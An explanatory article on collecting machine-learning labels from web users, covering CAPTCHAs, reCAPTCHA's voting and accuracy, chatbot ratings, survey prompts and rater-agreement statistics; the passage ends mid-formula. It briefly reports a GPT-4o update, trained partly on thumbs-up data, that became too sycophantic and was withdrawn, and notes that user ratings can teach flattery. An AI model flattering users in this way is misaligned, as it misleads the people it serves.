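# Training data from web users' answers to simple labelling prompts: quality, incentives and contamination

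## What a labelling prompt is, and who answers it

A labelling prompt is a short question that a website or app asks visitors about a single item, such as a photograph, a scanned word or a chatbot's reply. The visitor answers with a click or a few keystrokes, and the operator keeps the answer as a label, which records what the item is or how good the visitor found it. Some operators train machine-learning models on these labels. Examples include the grid of street photographs shown before many login pages, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply, and the one-question surveys beneath short videos. The labels cost very little because hardly anyone is paid to answer, but their quality is uncertain because most people are in the middle of doing something else.

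### How a model learns from labels

Suppose a developer wants a program that can tell whether a photograph contains a car. Supervised learning uses examples to do this, because rules written by hand work badly when a car may fill the frame or show only a bumper behind a tree. The developer gathers many photographs and obtains a label for each, 1 if it contains a car and 0 if it does not. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the photograph contains a car.

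At the start the parameters are random and p is worthless. For each photograph the training program compares p with the label y and works out a penalty, usually the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

If the label is 1, the penalty is 1.61 when the model returns 0.2 and 0.11 when it returns 0.9. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, moves on to more photographs, and usually goes through the whole collection many times. The developer then tests the model on photographs held back from training, since a model that has only memorised its examples is no use on new ones.

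In that formula, y is the answer somebody gave, whether or not it matches the photograph. Suppose a hurried visitor clicks "no" on a photograph of a car, and the half-trained model returns 0.9. The penalty is then 2.30, and the update pushes the model away from the right answer. Engineers call the gap between the labels in a training set and the true ones "label noise."

### Three tests for an incidental label

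An incidental label is an answer to an explicit question, given by someone (the respondent) who came to the site for a purpose other than labelling, and whom the site has not trained and knows little about as a judge of such items.

The closest earlier idea comes from Organisciak's 2013 conference paper *Incidental Crowdsourcing*, which defined the practice as gathering contributions "in an unobtrusive and non-critical way". On that definition, visitors can ignore the request, and the site still works if they all do. This excludes security checks that block access to a page, which are among the best-known sources of labels. It includes links that scholars happened to post on Twitter, though nobody had asked for them. The three tests instead admit compulsory questions and exclude signals that nobody requested.

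| Source of the label | Explicit question | Came for another purpose | Unknown and untrained | Incidental label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image CAPTCHA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thumbs-down on a chatbot reply | Yes, by a button | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Satisfaction survey | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a judge | Yes |
| Labelling game | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Click on a search result | No | Yes | Yes | No |
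| Citizen-science volunteer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paid crowd worker | Yes | No | Often no | No |

The clearest case of a labelling prompt is the image CAPTCHA, a test meant to let people through and keep programs out. Visitors who want to log in or buy a ticket mark the squares with cars because the page will not open otherwise. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply also answers a labelling prompt, provided a pair of marked buttons counts as a question. It gives a preference label, which records which output somebody likes and has no independent right answer to check it against. It can be unclear exactly what the user has judged. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots already in public use, reports that users typically press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common.

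Satisfaction surveys meet the third condition because a video platform does not know how carefully each viewer answers questions, even though it knows a great deal about what they watch. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the choices Satisfied, Dissatisfied and Uncertain. The question appears only after seven seconds of viewing or half the video. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question accompanies about 0.5 per cent of video views, and that fewer than 2 per cent of those questionnaires get a click. Kuaishou therefore gets less than one answer per 10,000 views, from people who may not resemble its other viewers.

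Li and colleagues checked the answers against viewers' behaviour. Viewers who chose Dissatisfied had engaged less with that video than they did on average, and viewers who chose Satisfied had engaged more, so the clicks are not random. But this comparison cannot show that the survey measures satisfaction better than behaviour does, because it uses behaviour to judge the survey.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) compares inferred interest with the interest viewers report. When Meta asked viewers how well videos matched their interests, they confirmed 48.3 per cent of the videos that its earlier rules of thumb had picked out as matches. For a model trained on the survey answers, the figure was 63.2 per cent. Part of that gain is to be expected, because Meta scored the model against the same kind of answer it had learned from.

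### Why a click is a different kind of evidence

A click on a search result doesn't count as an answer to a labelling prompt because nobody asked the searcher a question. The operator has to guess which question the click answers. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of Cornell students as they searched with Google. The students looked at the top two results almost equally often, but clicked on the top one far more. In a further round, the researchers secretly reversed the order of the results for some students. The average rank of a clicked link went from 2.66 under the normal order to 4.03 under the reversed one. If the students had clicked on the same pages in their new positions in a list of ten, it would have been about 8.3. The figures are rough because only eleven students supplied usable eye-tracking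 data for these two conditions, but both relevance and position clearly affected the clicks.

A standard way to pull the two apart is the position-based click model, which Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, write as a product:

P(click) = θₖ · ζ

Here θₖ is the probability that the searcher examines position k, and ζ is the probability that they find the item attractive for that query. If 90 per cent of searchers examine a result and 30 per cent of those find it attractive, it gets clicks 27 per cent of the time. The rate is the same if 30 per cent examine it and 90 per cent of those find it attractive, so click rates alone can't distinguish the two cases. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis point out that many different parameter values can generally fit the same click data equally well. Operators can separate the factors by showing an item in several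 positions, though this sometimes means showing a worse ranking.

An explicit prompt removes much of this guesswork. A visitor who answers "no" to "Does this photograph contain a car?" has given a negative answer, whereas a missing click may only mean that the searcher never scrolled down. The visitor may have answered without looking, but the operator at least knows which question was answered and can ask somebody else the same one.

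### Games, volunteers and paid workers

Labelling games are a borderline case of labelling prompts. In the ESP Game, two strangers see the same picture and score when they type the same word. Von Ahn and Dabbish, who introduced the game in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), stress that the rules never tell players to describe the picture. Players are told to guess what their partner will type, and the operator uses the words they agree on as labels for what is in the picture.

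The substitution worked rather well here. Fifteen people who had not played during the trial looked at 20 pictures, each shown with the first six words that players had agreed on. On average, they judged 5.1 of the six words useful for describing the picture, and they found 1.7 per cent of the words unrelated to it. But the 20 pictures came from those that already had more than five labels, so pictures on which players struggled to agree were less likely to be included.

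Citizen-science volunteers visit a project in order to label, and the project teaches them how. Volunteers at Galaxy Zoo have sorted galaxies by shape since 2007. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025) describes a recent round in which the organisers gave them a pop-up tutorial, examples for each question and a field guide. Most of the answers came from highly engaged volunteers. Somebody who classifies hundreds of galaxies leaves a much longer record than a visitor who solves one CAPTCHA a week, and the project can use that record to weight their answers. *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (2025) reports that Galaxy Zoo's weighting gives about 5 per cent of classifiers almost no influence.

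Galaxy Zoo has traditionally collected about 40 classifications per galaxy. For most of the galaxies in the Euclid round, which supplied training data for a model, the organisers asked for five. They accepted noisier labels to get a wider variety of galaxies, provided the training method could handle uncertain labels.

Paid crowd workers also visit a site specifically to label. Their employer can test them before they start, score their answers and refuse to pay for bad ones. More than 49,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled 3.2 million images for ImageNet, the collection behind much of the progress in image recognition. Pay also tempts workers to finish as many items per hour as possible. Much of the research on label quality studied paid workers, so its findings should be applied cautiously to unpaid users who meet a prompt while doing something else.

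Answers depend on the design of the prompt as well as on the person. Organisciak compared ratings of the same best-selling apps in two stores. Google Play let users rate with two clicks, while Amazon's store also required a title and a written review. Average ratings were higher on Google Play, but a simple adjustment made the two distributions nearly identical. Organisciak inferred that the easier method did not reduce quality, which is a generous reading, because two distributions can have the same shape even if neither reflects how good the apps are.

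### From labelling games to chatbot ratings

The Open Mind Initiative, which began around 1999, fed online volunteers' answers to learning algorithms before the ESP Game existed. The game collected answers on a larger scale. It went online on 9 August 2003, and within four months 13,630 players had produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Image search lacked such labels and relied on file names and nearby text. When von Ahn and Dabbish searched Google Images for "car", the first result was a map of Chicago stored as car.gif. From the start, they listed training sets for machine learning among the uses for their labels.

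Google licensed the game and launched it as Google Image Labeler on 31 August 2006. Softpedia's *Is based on the ESP Game developed by Luis von Ahn* (2006) described it a few days later as a way to improve image search. In 2007 reCAPTCHA began using answers to a security check to transcribe scanned books. Google closed Image Labeler in 2011 and brought it back in 2016 without the partner and most of the game elements. Visitors now picked a category, such as cars, and said whether each image belonged in it.

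The revived Image Labeler is a rare case in which the operator states plainly where the answers go. Google's help pages tell visitors that their responses help verify labels on images "that we use to train machine-learning models", that these models serve products such as Photos and Image Search, and that Google periodically shares some of the verified labels in Open Images, a public dataset. *I’m not sure about the answer. What should I do?* adds that the work is an unpaid "community effort" and that visitors can skip a picture if they feel very unsure about it. *Find your passion*, the welcome page of Google's broader Crowdsource project, also mentions machine learning. People who open such a page have come to label, whereas somebody trying to log in is unlikely to read a help page first. Image Labeler's users are therefore volunteers, though untrained, and its openness about their task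 puts their answers outside the definition of an incidental label.

Preference labels became prominent with chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update of GPT-4o that was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release because the model had become too sycophantic. Publications from January 2026 describe the Kuaishou and Meta surveys. Meanwhile, the use of CAPTCHA data has narrowed, at least on paper. Under terms introduced in 2026, Google may use reCAPTCHA data only to provide, maintain and secure that service, according to heise's *No more data collection frenzy*.

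### The seven assumptions

An operator who trains a model on incidental labels relies on a chain of assumptions, whether or not anyone has written them down.

1. Respondents are usually right. Shown a photograph of a car, most of them answer "car".
2. Their errors cancel when the operator combines several answers to the same item into one consensus label. This works if different people slip on different photographs, and fails if the same badly lit van fools everybody.
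3. The errors left over do little harm to the model.
4. Respondents have a reason to try, even though nobody pays them and a careless answer often costs them nothing.
5. Few respondents deceive on purpose, whether for amusement or to poison the data, that is, to change what the model learns.
6. The answer expresses what the model should learn. With cars this is nearly automatic. A thumbs-up may express gratitude or agreement when the developer wanted a verdict on accuracy.
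7. The respondent is a person.

Some of these assumptions matter more than others. If respondents are right only slightly more often than wrong, an operator can compensate by collecting more answers per item, as long as the mistakes are independent. More answers don't help when the question measures the wrong thing. If users sincerely give a thumbs-up to flattering replies, for example, collecting more of their ratings still teaches the model to flatter. The assumptions also depend on one another. A site that gives people no reason to try gets more careless answers, which lowers the share of correct ones. A single program answering under a thousand names repeats the same mistakes, so its errors add up where independent errors would have cancelled out.

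## How reCAPTCHA collected transcriptions from a security check

A group at Carnegie Mellon University launched reCAPTCHA, a CAPTCHA that also transcribed scanned pages, in May 2007. In the original version, visitors had to type two distorted words. The operator knew one of them, and the other was a word in a scanned page that software had failed to recognise. Everyone who passed the check therefore also transcribed a word. The group published its method for combining the answers and a test of the results, so the case offers unusually firm evidence on the first two assumptions, that respondents are usually right and that their errors cancel.

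At first, these answers went straight into searchable copies of old books and newspapers, not into training data. Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and later described further uses, including datasets for machine learning.

### From a scanned page to an agreed word

Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA*, describe how the system chose which words to show to the public. Two optical character recognition programs, which convert pictures of print into text, read the same page separately. Software lined up the two outputs and marked a word as suspicious if the programs read it differently or if it was missing from an English dictionary. At least one program had misread about 96 per cent of the suspicious words, and both had correctly read 99.74 per cent of the rest.

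The system distorted each suspicious word further and showed it beside a control word, whose spelling the operator knew. The two appeared in random order, so visitors couldn't tell from position which one the system could check. The control word alone determined whether a visitor passed. When visitors typed it correctly, the system counted their other answer as a vote on the suspicious word.

Each visitor's answer counted as one vote and each program's reading as half a vote. A spelling needed at least 2.5 votes to win. Suppose an 1865 newspaper contains the word "kettle" with a smudged letter. One program reads "kettle" and the other "kettie", so reCAPTCHA shows the word to visitors.

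| Step | Votes for "kettle" | Votes for "kettie" | Votes for "kettles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two programs read the page | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First visitor types "kettle" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second visitor types "kettles" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Third visitor types "kettle" | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The third answer settles the word. Two answers would have been enough if the second visitor had also typed "kettle". If both programs had misread the word, two matching answers would have produced only 2 votes, and the system would have needed a third visitor. According to von Ahn and colleagues, the exact weights mattered little to accuracy as long as a person counted for more than a program.

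When the first three visitors agreed on a spelling that neither program had found, the word became a control word. The operator therefore did not have to pay anyone to prepare control words, and each one was a word that both programs had misread. The check did rely on earlier visitors' honesty, although von Ahn and colleagues judged it infeasible for an attacker to corrupt the stock of control words with false answers.

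Visitors who couldn't read a word could press a button to ask for a new pair. The system discarded a word as unreadable if six people rejected it before any spelling had been accepted. After visitors had transcribed or rejected all the suspicious words in a text, software corrected some predictable human mistakes.

Two answers were enough for 67.87 per cent of the words, three for 17.86 per cent, and four for 7.10 per cent. Only 4.06 per cent needed six or more, including the unreadable ones. Two visitors can supply only 2 votes, so every word settled by two answers must also have matched at least one program's reading. People were therefore confirming a program's reading for about two-thirds of the words.

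The rule can still fail when visitors repeat a program's mistake. If each visitor had a 1 in 200 chance of typing "kettie", two in a row would both type it once in 40,000 times if their errors were independent. But a smudge might make "kettle" look like "nettle" to one program and to most visitors. Because reCAPTCHA showed each word on its own, visitors could not use the rest of the sentence to correct the reading, and the system would accept "nettle".

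### The test on old newspapers

To find out how often this happened, von Ahn and colleagues randomly sampled 50 *New York Times* articles from 1860, 1865, 1908, 1935 and 1970, containing 24,080 words in total. Two professionals transcribed them by hand to provide a standard for comparison. A word counted as correct only if every letter was right.

reCAPTCHA made 216 errors, an accuracy of 99.1 per cent. One of the text-recognition programs, working alone, made 3,976 errors and reached 83.5 per cent. Both programs misread 7.3 per cent of the words, so even a perfect judge choosing between their two readings would have stopped at 92.7 per cent. The visitors must have supplied many correct spellings that neither program had proposed.

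The professional transcriptions originally contained 189 errors, almost as many as reCAPTCHA's, even though the professionals could see the words before and after each one. Von Ahn and colleagues suggest that several independent readings sometimes protect better against typing slips than two transcribers do. They suspect that the professional errors arose when the two transcribers typed a word differently and someone resolved the difference wrongly.

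The comparison may favour reCAPTCHA slightly. The researchers rechecked the professional transcription wherever a word had counted as an error, and corrected the transcription if it was wrong. If reCAPTCHA and the professionals had made the same mistake, the word would have counted as correct and would not have been rechecked. Such shared mistakes are probably rare, but they are most likely on the worst-printed words.

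The 99.1 per cent accuracy figure also covers the easy words, which visitors never saw. In books, the filter marked about a quarter of all words as suspicious. If the share was similar in the newspaper articles, visitors transcribed about 6,000 words. Even if all 216 errors were among those, about 96.4 per cent of the visitors' readings were right. The true figure is probably higher, because the most common errors arose when the programs misplaced the boundaries between words or missed words altogether, so that visitors never had the chance to transcribe them.

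### The first year's answers

In reCAPTCHA's first year, people solved more than 1.2 billion challenges and deciphered over 440 million suspicious words, or one word for every 2.7 challenges. Von Ahn and colleagues equated this to more than 17,600 books, assuming that each book had 100,000 words and that visitors needed to decipher a quarter of them. By the end of that year, more than 40,000 websites had registered, and visitors were transcribing over 4 million words a day. The researchers estimated that matching this rate without text recognition would take more than 1,500 professionals working 40 hours a week, because they would have to type every word in each book.

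The University of Arizona's *Humans Help Solve Problems Computers Can't* reports a later talk in which von Ahn said reCAPTCHA was transcribing 100 million words a day, or about 2 million books a year.

The extra word did not measurably slow visitors down. In a trial on the group's website, 1,000 randomly chosen users took an average of 13.51 seconds to solve a conventional CAPTCHA of seven random characters. Another 1,000 took 13.06 seconds to solve a reCAPTCHA, because two English words are about as quick to type as a random string. The lack of delay made reCAPTCHA easy for websites to adopt, though the trial did not measure the total unpaid time people have spent on it.

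Visitors passed 96.1 per cent of the time across more than a billion responses. The researchers inferred visitors' locations from internet addresses and found pass rates of 97.1 to 97.4 per cent in English-speaking countries and 92.6 to 96.9 per cent elsewhere. Visitors from the lowest-scoring country failed nearly three times as often as those from the highest. Visitors also did better with longer control words, passing 93.7 per cent of the time with four-letter words and 96.7 per cent with seven-letter ones. Longer words helped less in countries where English was not the native language, which fits the researchers' explanation that people who know English use the visible letters to work out the rest.

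These rates are for control words, and a word could become a control only after three visitors in a row had read it the same way. The unknown words included some that nobody could read, so the pass rate probably overstates how often a single visitor read an unknown word correctly.

Visitors who failed a challenge were also more likely to fail the next one. Those who tried again within 30 seconds passed only 89.9 per cent of the time. If every failure had been a random typing error, second attempts would have gone about as well as first ones. Some visitors must have been worse at the task than others, or some may have been programs. Treating all respondents as equally reliable discards this information, as reCAPTCHA did by giving exactly one vote to each person who typed the control word correctly.

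### Why the task suited strangers

A printed word has one correct spelling, which someone can check against the page, and a great many possible wrong ones. Two people typing letters at random will almost never produce the same word, so when two visitors agree, they have very likely both read it. Agreement is much weaker evidence for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, because two people answering at random agree half the time.

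The programs' guesses also reduced the work people had to do. The programs read most of the page unaided and left people only the words that were likely to be wrong. Their half-votes on those words often made a third human answer unnecessary. An operator who asks users which of two jokes is funnier has no comparable guesses to start from.

reCAPTCHA served millions of challenges a day, so it could discard the answers of everyone who failed the control word, show a disputed word to six people, and still finish thousands of books. Visitors also had a reason to read carefully, because a wrong answer on the control word kept them out. A website with a few hundred visitors a day could use the same voting rule, but disputed words would take much longer to settle.

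Von Ahn and colleagues noted that computers were also worse than people at recognising objects, and hoped that a similar method might label large numbers of images. That was a reasonable hope in 2008, but the accuracy they had measured was for English print.

### Street numbers and picture grids

In 2012 reCAPTCHA began to include photographs from Google Street View, which are taken along public roads. Google's reCAPTCHA product page, *Easy on humans*, explains that people verified text visible in these photographs and that Google used the results to make Maps "more precise and complete". A house number shares most of the advantages of a printed word, since it has one right answer, many possible wrong ones, and a practical use.

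Google's best-documented model for reading house numbers was trained on labels typed by human operators, not on visitors' reCAPTCHA answers. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, who worked on Google's Street View and reCAPTCHA teams, describe the model in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They had tens of millions of street numbers that operators had transcribed for an existing mapping process, and they thank an operations team in India for the labelling. Those labels also contained errors, partly because the researchers trained the model on smaller crops than the operators had seen, and the cropping sometimes cut off digits.

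Their model returned a probability with each reading, so Google could keep readings above a chosen threshold and discard the rest. With the threshold set to match human operators' accuracy of about 98 per cent, the model could handle 89 per cent of the images in the researchers' large internal collection. It later read close to 100 million street numbers worldwide. Visitors may have verified some numbers for Maps during the same years, but nothing in this paper indicates that their answers trained the model.

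Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a similar model on millions of CAPTCHA images, and it read the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Shet (2014) cited this result in *Are you a robot?*, where Google announced that distorted text alone was no longer a dependable test. Google introduced a checkbox marked "I'm not a robot". Risk-analysis software examined how the visitor behaved before, during and after the click, and most visitors passed without a further test. If the analysis was inconclusive, the software could show another challenge, such as a grid in which the visitor had to tap every picture that matched a clue (Shet's examples were cats and turkeys).

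This changed who supplied the labels. The original reCAPTCHA had challenged everybody, but in one week more than 60 per cent of WordPress's traffic on reCAPTCHA and more than 80 per cent of the traffic from Humble Bundle, an online shop, met no challenge. Only visitors the software could not confidently clear still had to label pictures, and programs were presumably more common among them than among visitors as a whole. Showing pictures only to doubtful visitors produces fewer answers, and they come from a less trustworthy group.

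The pictures are also harder to mark. If a corner of a traffic light's casing crosses into the next square, careful people may disagree about whether that square counts. Neither Shet nor Google's product page gives a voting rule for picture answers or a measurement of their accuracy. The 99.1 per cent figure from the newspaper test does not measure how well visitors labelled buses or crossings.

reCAPTCHA still includes picture challenges. In *Google wants you to prove you're human*, McNeal (2026) reported in July that Google was testing a check in which visitors wave or make other gestures at a webcam. Those who cannot do so get a visual or audio challenge. A gesture may show that a person is present, but it does not provide Google with a label for a picture.

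### What Google has said about the answers

On the same product page, Google states that each solved CAPTCHA helps to "digitize text, annotate images, and build machine learning datasets". It says that human-labelled images go into datasets that can train machine-learning systems, and that research communities benefit. The page has no date, but Google had published the passage by June 2017, when Sobel (2017) quoted it in *Are reCAPTCHA datasets public?*. Sobel, who was doing research in machine learning, asked whether outsiders could use the data, but the thread shows no reply.

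The statement shows that Google collected answers to picture challenges for machine learning. It does not name a model trained on them, give the size of any dataset, or explain how Google combined the answers, so there is very little evidence for judging the labels' effect on a particular product.

The best-known claim is that people who click on crossings and motorcycles are training driverless cars. This is plausible, because the grids often show what a driver sees and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns the driverless-car developer Waymo. Healy asked Waymo about the claim for *Every time you prove you’re human to captcha*, but the company declined to confirm it and said only that it used many labelling methods. The engineers Healy consulted were guessing. One, at a rival carmaker, thought the claim made sense given Google's history. Michael Cutter, a computer-vision specialist at an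 agricultural technology company, could not imagine Google wasting such data, but suspected that it served mainly to check models' decisions. Another engineer thought that Google's algorithms generated so much of their own training data that Google hardly needed human confirmation.

In 2021 a Google spokesperson denied that reCAPTCHA answers trained Waymo's cars and said that Google used them only to improve Maps. The earlier product page was broader, mentioning research communities and artificial intelligence in general. Google may have changed its practice in between, or the spokesperson may have been speaking only of the street pictures. The claim that the answers trained driverless cars is based on how the pictures look and on outsiders' guesses.

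### The terms since April 2026

Until 2026 Google acted as an independent data controller for reCAPTCHA, which in European data-protection law meant that it decided why and how to process personal data. According to heise, this role worried critics because data from a security check could flow unnoticed into Google's advertising profiles. In January 2026 a Google staff member told customers that the company would give up the role (Sheik, 2026, *Switching Google’s role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor*).

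Since 2 April 2026, websites that use reCAPTCHA have been the sole controllers of their visitors' data, and Google has been a processor, which handles the data on their behalf. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Google Cloud promises to use "Customer Data" only to provide, maintain and secure the service. Google's general privacy policy and terms of use no longer apply to reCAPTCHA, so Google removed the references to them from the reCAPTCHA badge.

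On a plain reading, Google may no longer pass new customer data to a mapping team or a driverless-car company for their own purposes. It may still train reCAPTCHA's own models on visitors' answers, since the service has to recognise new threats. The answers could also help Google decide which pictures work as challenges.

It is less clear whether the limit covers the labels themselves. Neither Sheik nor Google Cloud mentions answers to picture challenges. A record that a particular visitor clicked on a particular square is plainly data about that visitor, but a consensus label saying that a photograph contains a bus describes only the photograph once every link to the people who answered is removed. Whether Google may reuse such a label depends on how the contracts define customer data and on what happens when Google combines or anonymises that data.

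Customers may have little say in how Google processes the data. One person who replied to Sheik's announcement asked how a website could give Google instructions when Google had written the agreement and customers could only accept it. Another asked whether customers would be able to audit Google's processing without prohibitive cost. A European data protection officer welcomed the change but pointed out that Google could not run one standard service under different instructions from every customer.

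The two pages also don't cover what happens to the answers Google collected before April 2026. By then, Google had been collecting them for more than 16 years under terms that let it decide what to use them for. A limit on processing new data does not by itself delete old datasets or change models already trained on the answers.

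## Measuring the reliability of respondents and removing careless answers

An operator who collects labels from strangers has to decide whose answers to keep. reCAPTCHA made this decision using a control word, which worked because hardly anyone types a distorted word correctly by luck. A random answer to a balanced yes-or-no question is right half the time, so the operator needs more evidence to tell a careful visitor from a careless one. The operator also needs to know why a visitor was wrong, because many mistakes come from visitors whose answers are worth keeping.

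### Four sources of mistakes

People who aren't trying to deceive give wrong labels for four main reasons. A slip is a momentary error by someone who knows the answer, such as tapping the wrong button. *More than just noise* defines a careless answer as one from someone who fails to read the question or process it adequately. Other respondents pay attention but misunderstand the instructions. Finally, some items are ambiguous, and careful people who understood the question still disagree about them.

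Suppose four visitors each say whether 100 photographs contain a bus. Ten of the photographs do, and every visitor gets ten answers wrong.

| Source | The ten wrong answers | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Scattered over all kinds of photograph | Keep the answers, since other visitors will usually outvote the slips |
| Carelessness | All ten buses, because the visitor pressed "no" every time | Remove the visitor |
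| Misread instructions | Ten trams, which the visitor counted as buses | Reword the question and discard the answers about trams |
| Ambiguous items | Ten blurred vehicles that also divided other visitors | Keep the visitor and record the doubt, or find a clearer photograph |

All four visitors are 90 per cent accurate, but only the one who pressed "no" every time gave the operator no information. Removing the person who counted trams would discard 90 correct answers, and the next visitor might read the question the same way. Removing the person who misjudged blurred vehicles would make those photographs look clearer than they are.

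Ambiguous items account for much of the disagreement. *Minority Reports* (2025) examined two sets of image labels and found that most images drew few dissenting answers, while a small group drew many. Some of the disputed objects were far away, partly hidden or blurred. Misunderstood rules can matter too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that contained planted errors. They corrected 82 per cent of the spelling errors, such as two confused digits, but their accuracy was only 31 per cent when they had to understand the labelling rules to spot the error.

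Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, tried to separate these sources statistically. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another for 500 pairs of sentences, then reviewed their own and each other's labels two months later. Measured against the consensus, error rates varied more between items than between annotators. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, but this figure is partly circular because Chew and colleagues used the pattern of answers to decide which items were ambiguous. When they instead counted a label as wrong only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, nearly all the variation was between annotators. Whether errors seem to come from the items or the annotators therefore depends on what counts as an error, and four annotators are too few to settle this for web users in general.

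### Accuracy for each class

Overall accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. If most photographs contain no bus, a visitor who always presses "no" will score well on this measure. Accuracy per class, the share of items in each class that a respondent labels correctly, makes the problem visible because the same visitor scores 100 per cent on photographs without a bus and zero on photographs with one.

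A confusion matrix shows how often a respondent gives each answer to items of each class, with a row for each true class and a column for each possible answer. Ipeirotis (2011) showed the matrix of a real crowd worker who sorted websites into those suitable for everyone (G) and adult sites (X).

| True class | Worker answers G | Worker answers X |
|---|---|---|
| G | 99.947% | 0.053% |
| X | 99.153% | 0.847% |

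If 90 per cent of the websites were G, this worker would be right about 90 per cent of the time. Yet a G from the worker would add almost no information, because the chance that the site really was G would be 90 per cent both before and after the answer. An X would raise the chance of an adult site from 10 to 64 per cent, but the worker would hardly ever give one.

To fill in such a matrix, the operator needs a fair number of answers from the same person in every class, so a visitor who labels two photographs and leaves has not given enough. The operator also needs the true labels or, as in several of the methods for combining answers, an estimate of them from other people's answers.

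### Agreement corrected for chance

Operators who don't know the true labels often measure how much respondents agree. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two respondents give the same answer. Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that this share can be high by chance alone when one answer is much more common than the other.

Suppose two raters never look at the photographs, and each says "no" at random 95 per cent of the time. Both say "no" to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of the items and "yes" to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent, so they agree on 90.5 per cent.

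Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement, and Aₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportions of "yes" and "no" but answered without regard to the item. For the two raters above, both are 0.905, so kappa is 0 / 0.095 = 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

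Kappa also depends on how common each class is. The next table compares the random raters with two careful ones, who are each right 95 per cent of the time on either class and make their mistakes independently.

| Raters | Photographs with a bus | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 95% "no" | Any share | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0 |
| Careful | 5% | 90.5% | 82.8% | 0.45 |
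| Careful | 50% | 90.5% | 50% | 0.81 |

The careful raters are equally good in both rows, but their kappa is much lower when buses are rare. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) notes that the usual verbal scale, from "poor" to "almost perfect", has no universally accepted thresholds. A kappa of 0.45 might reflect mediocre raters or rare buses, so the operator should report the class proportions beside it.

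Cohen's kappa needs two raters who have labelled the same items. Web visitors rarely provide that, since each one answers a few items and leaves. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and tolerates missing answers:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between answers to the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, which the operator estimates from the whole pool of answers. If two answers to the same photograph differ 20 per cent of the time, and two answers picked at random from the pool differ 50 per cent of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. On a rating scale, the operator can give large differences more weight than small ones. With squared differences, for example, a pair of ratings of 1 and 3 counts as four times the disagreement of a pair of 1 and 2.

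### What control items can prove

A control item lets the operator check a respondent against a known answer instead of against other people's answers. The operator mixes control items with the rest, without identifying them, and sets a pass mark.

Suppose visitors must get at least four of five yes-or-no control items right. Guessing produces 32 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. One has all five right and five have exactly four right, so a visitor who guesses passes 6 times in 32, or 19 per cent of the time. An honest visitor who gets each item right 90 per cent of the time passes with probability 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.92, and so fails 8 per cent of the time.

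| Pass mark | Guesser passes | Honest visitor (90% accurate) fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 41% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 7% |

Requiring correct answers on all five control items stops most guessers but also turns away two in five honest visitors. The operator has to use more control items to lower both error rates.

The choice of control items also affects how well the four-of-five rule catches careless visitors. If the operator draws them from ordinary photographs, of which 5 per cent contain a bus, a visitor who always presses "no" passes 98 per cent of the time. The same visitor always fails if the operator chooses two photographs with buses and three without, because only three of the answers are right.

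Most people who meet a labelling prompt won't answer five control items. Suppose each visitor answers one control item and one new item, 20 per cent of visitors guess, and the rest are right 90 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that somebody who passed was guessing:

P(guesser | pass) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.12

The check lowers the share of guessers only from 20 to 12 per cent. Failing it is also weak evidence of guessing. Of 1,000 visitors, 100 guessers and 80 honest people fail, so 44 per cent of those removed were honest. Removing everyone who fails raises the accuracy of the new labels from 82 to 85 per cent, but the operator uses half of all questions on items with known answers and discards 18 per cent of the new labels.

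Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out how many control items to use when each person answers a fixed number of items. They studied numerical estimates, such as prices, in which each person tends to guess too high or too low. The operator measures that bias on k control items and subtracts it from the other answers. If each new item receives r answers, and σ² is the variance of a single answer once the bias is removed, the expected squared error is:

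error = (σ² / r) · (1 + 1/k)

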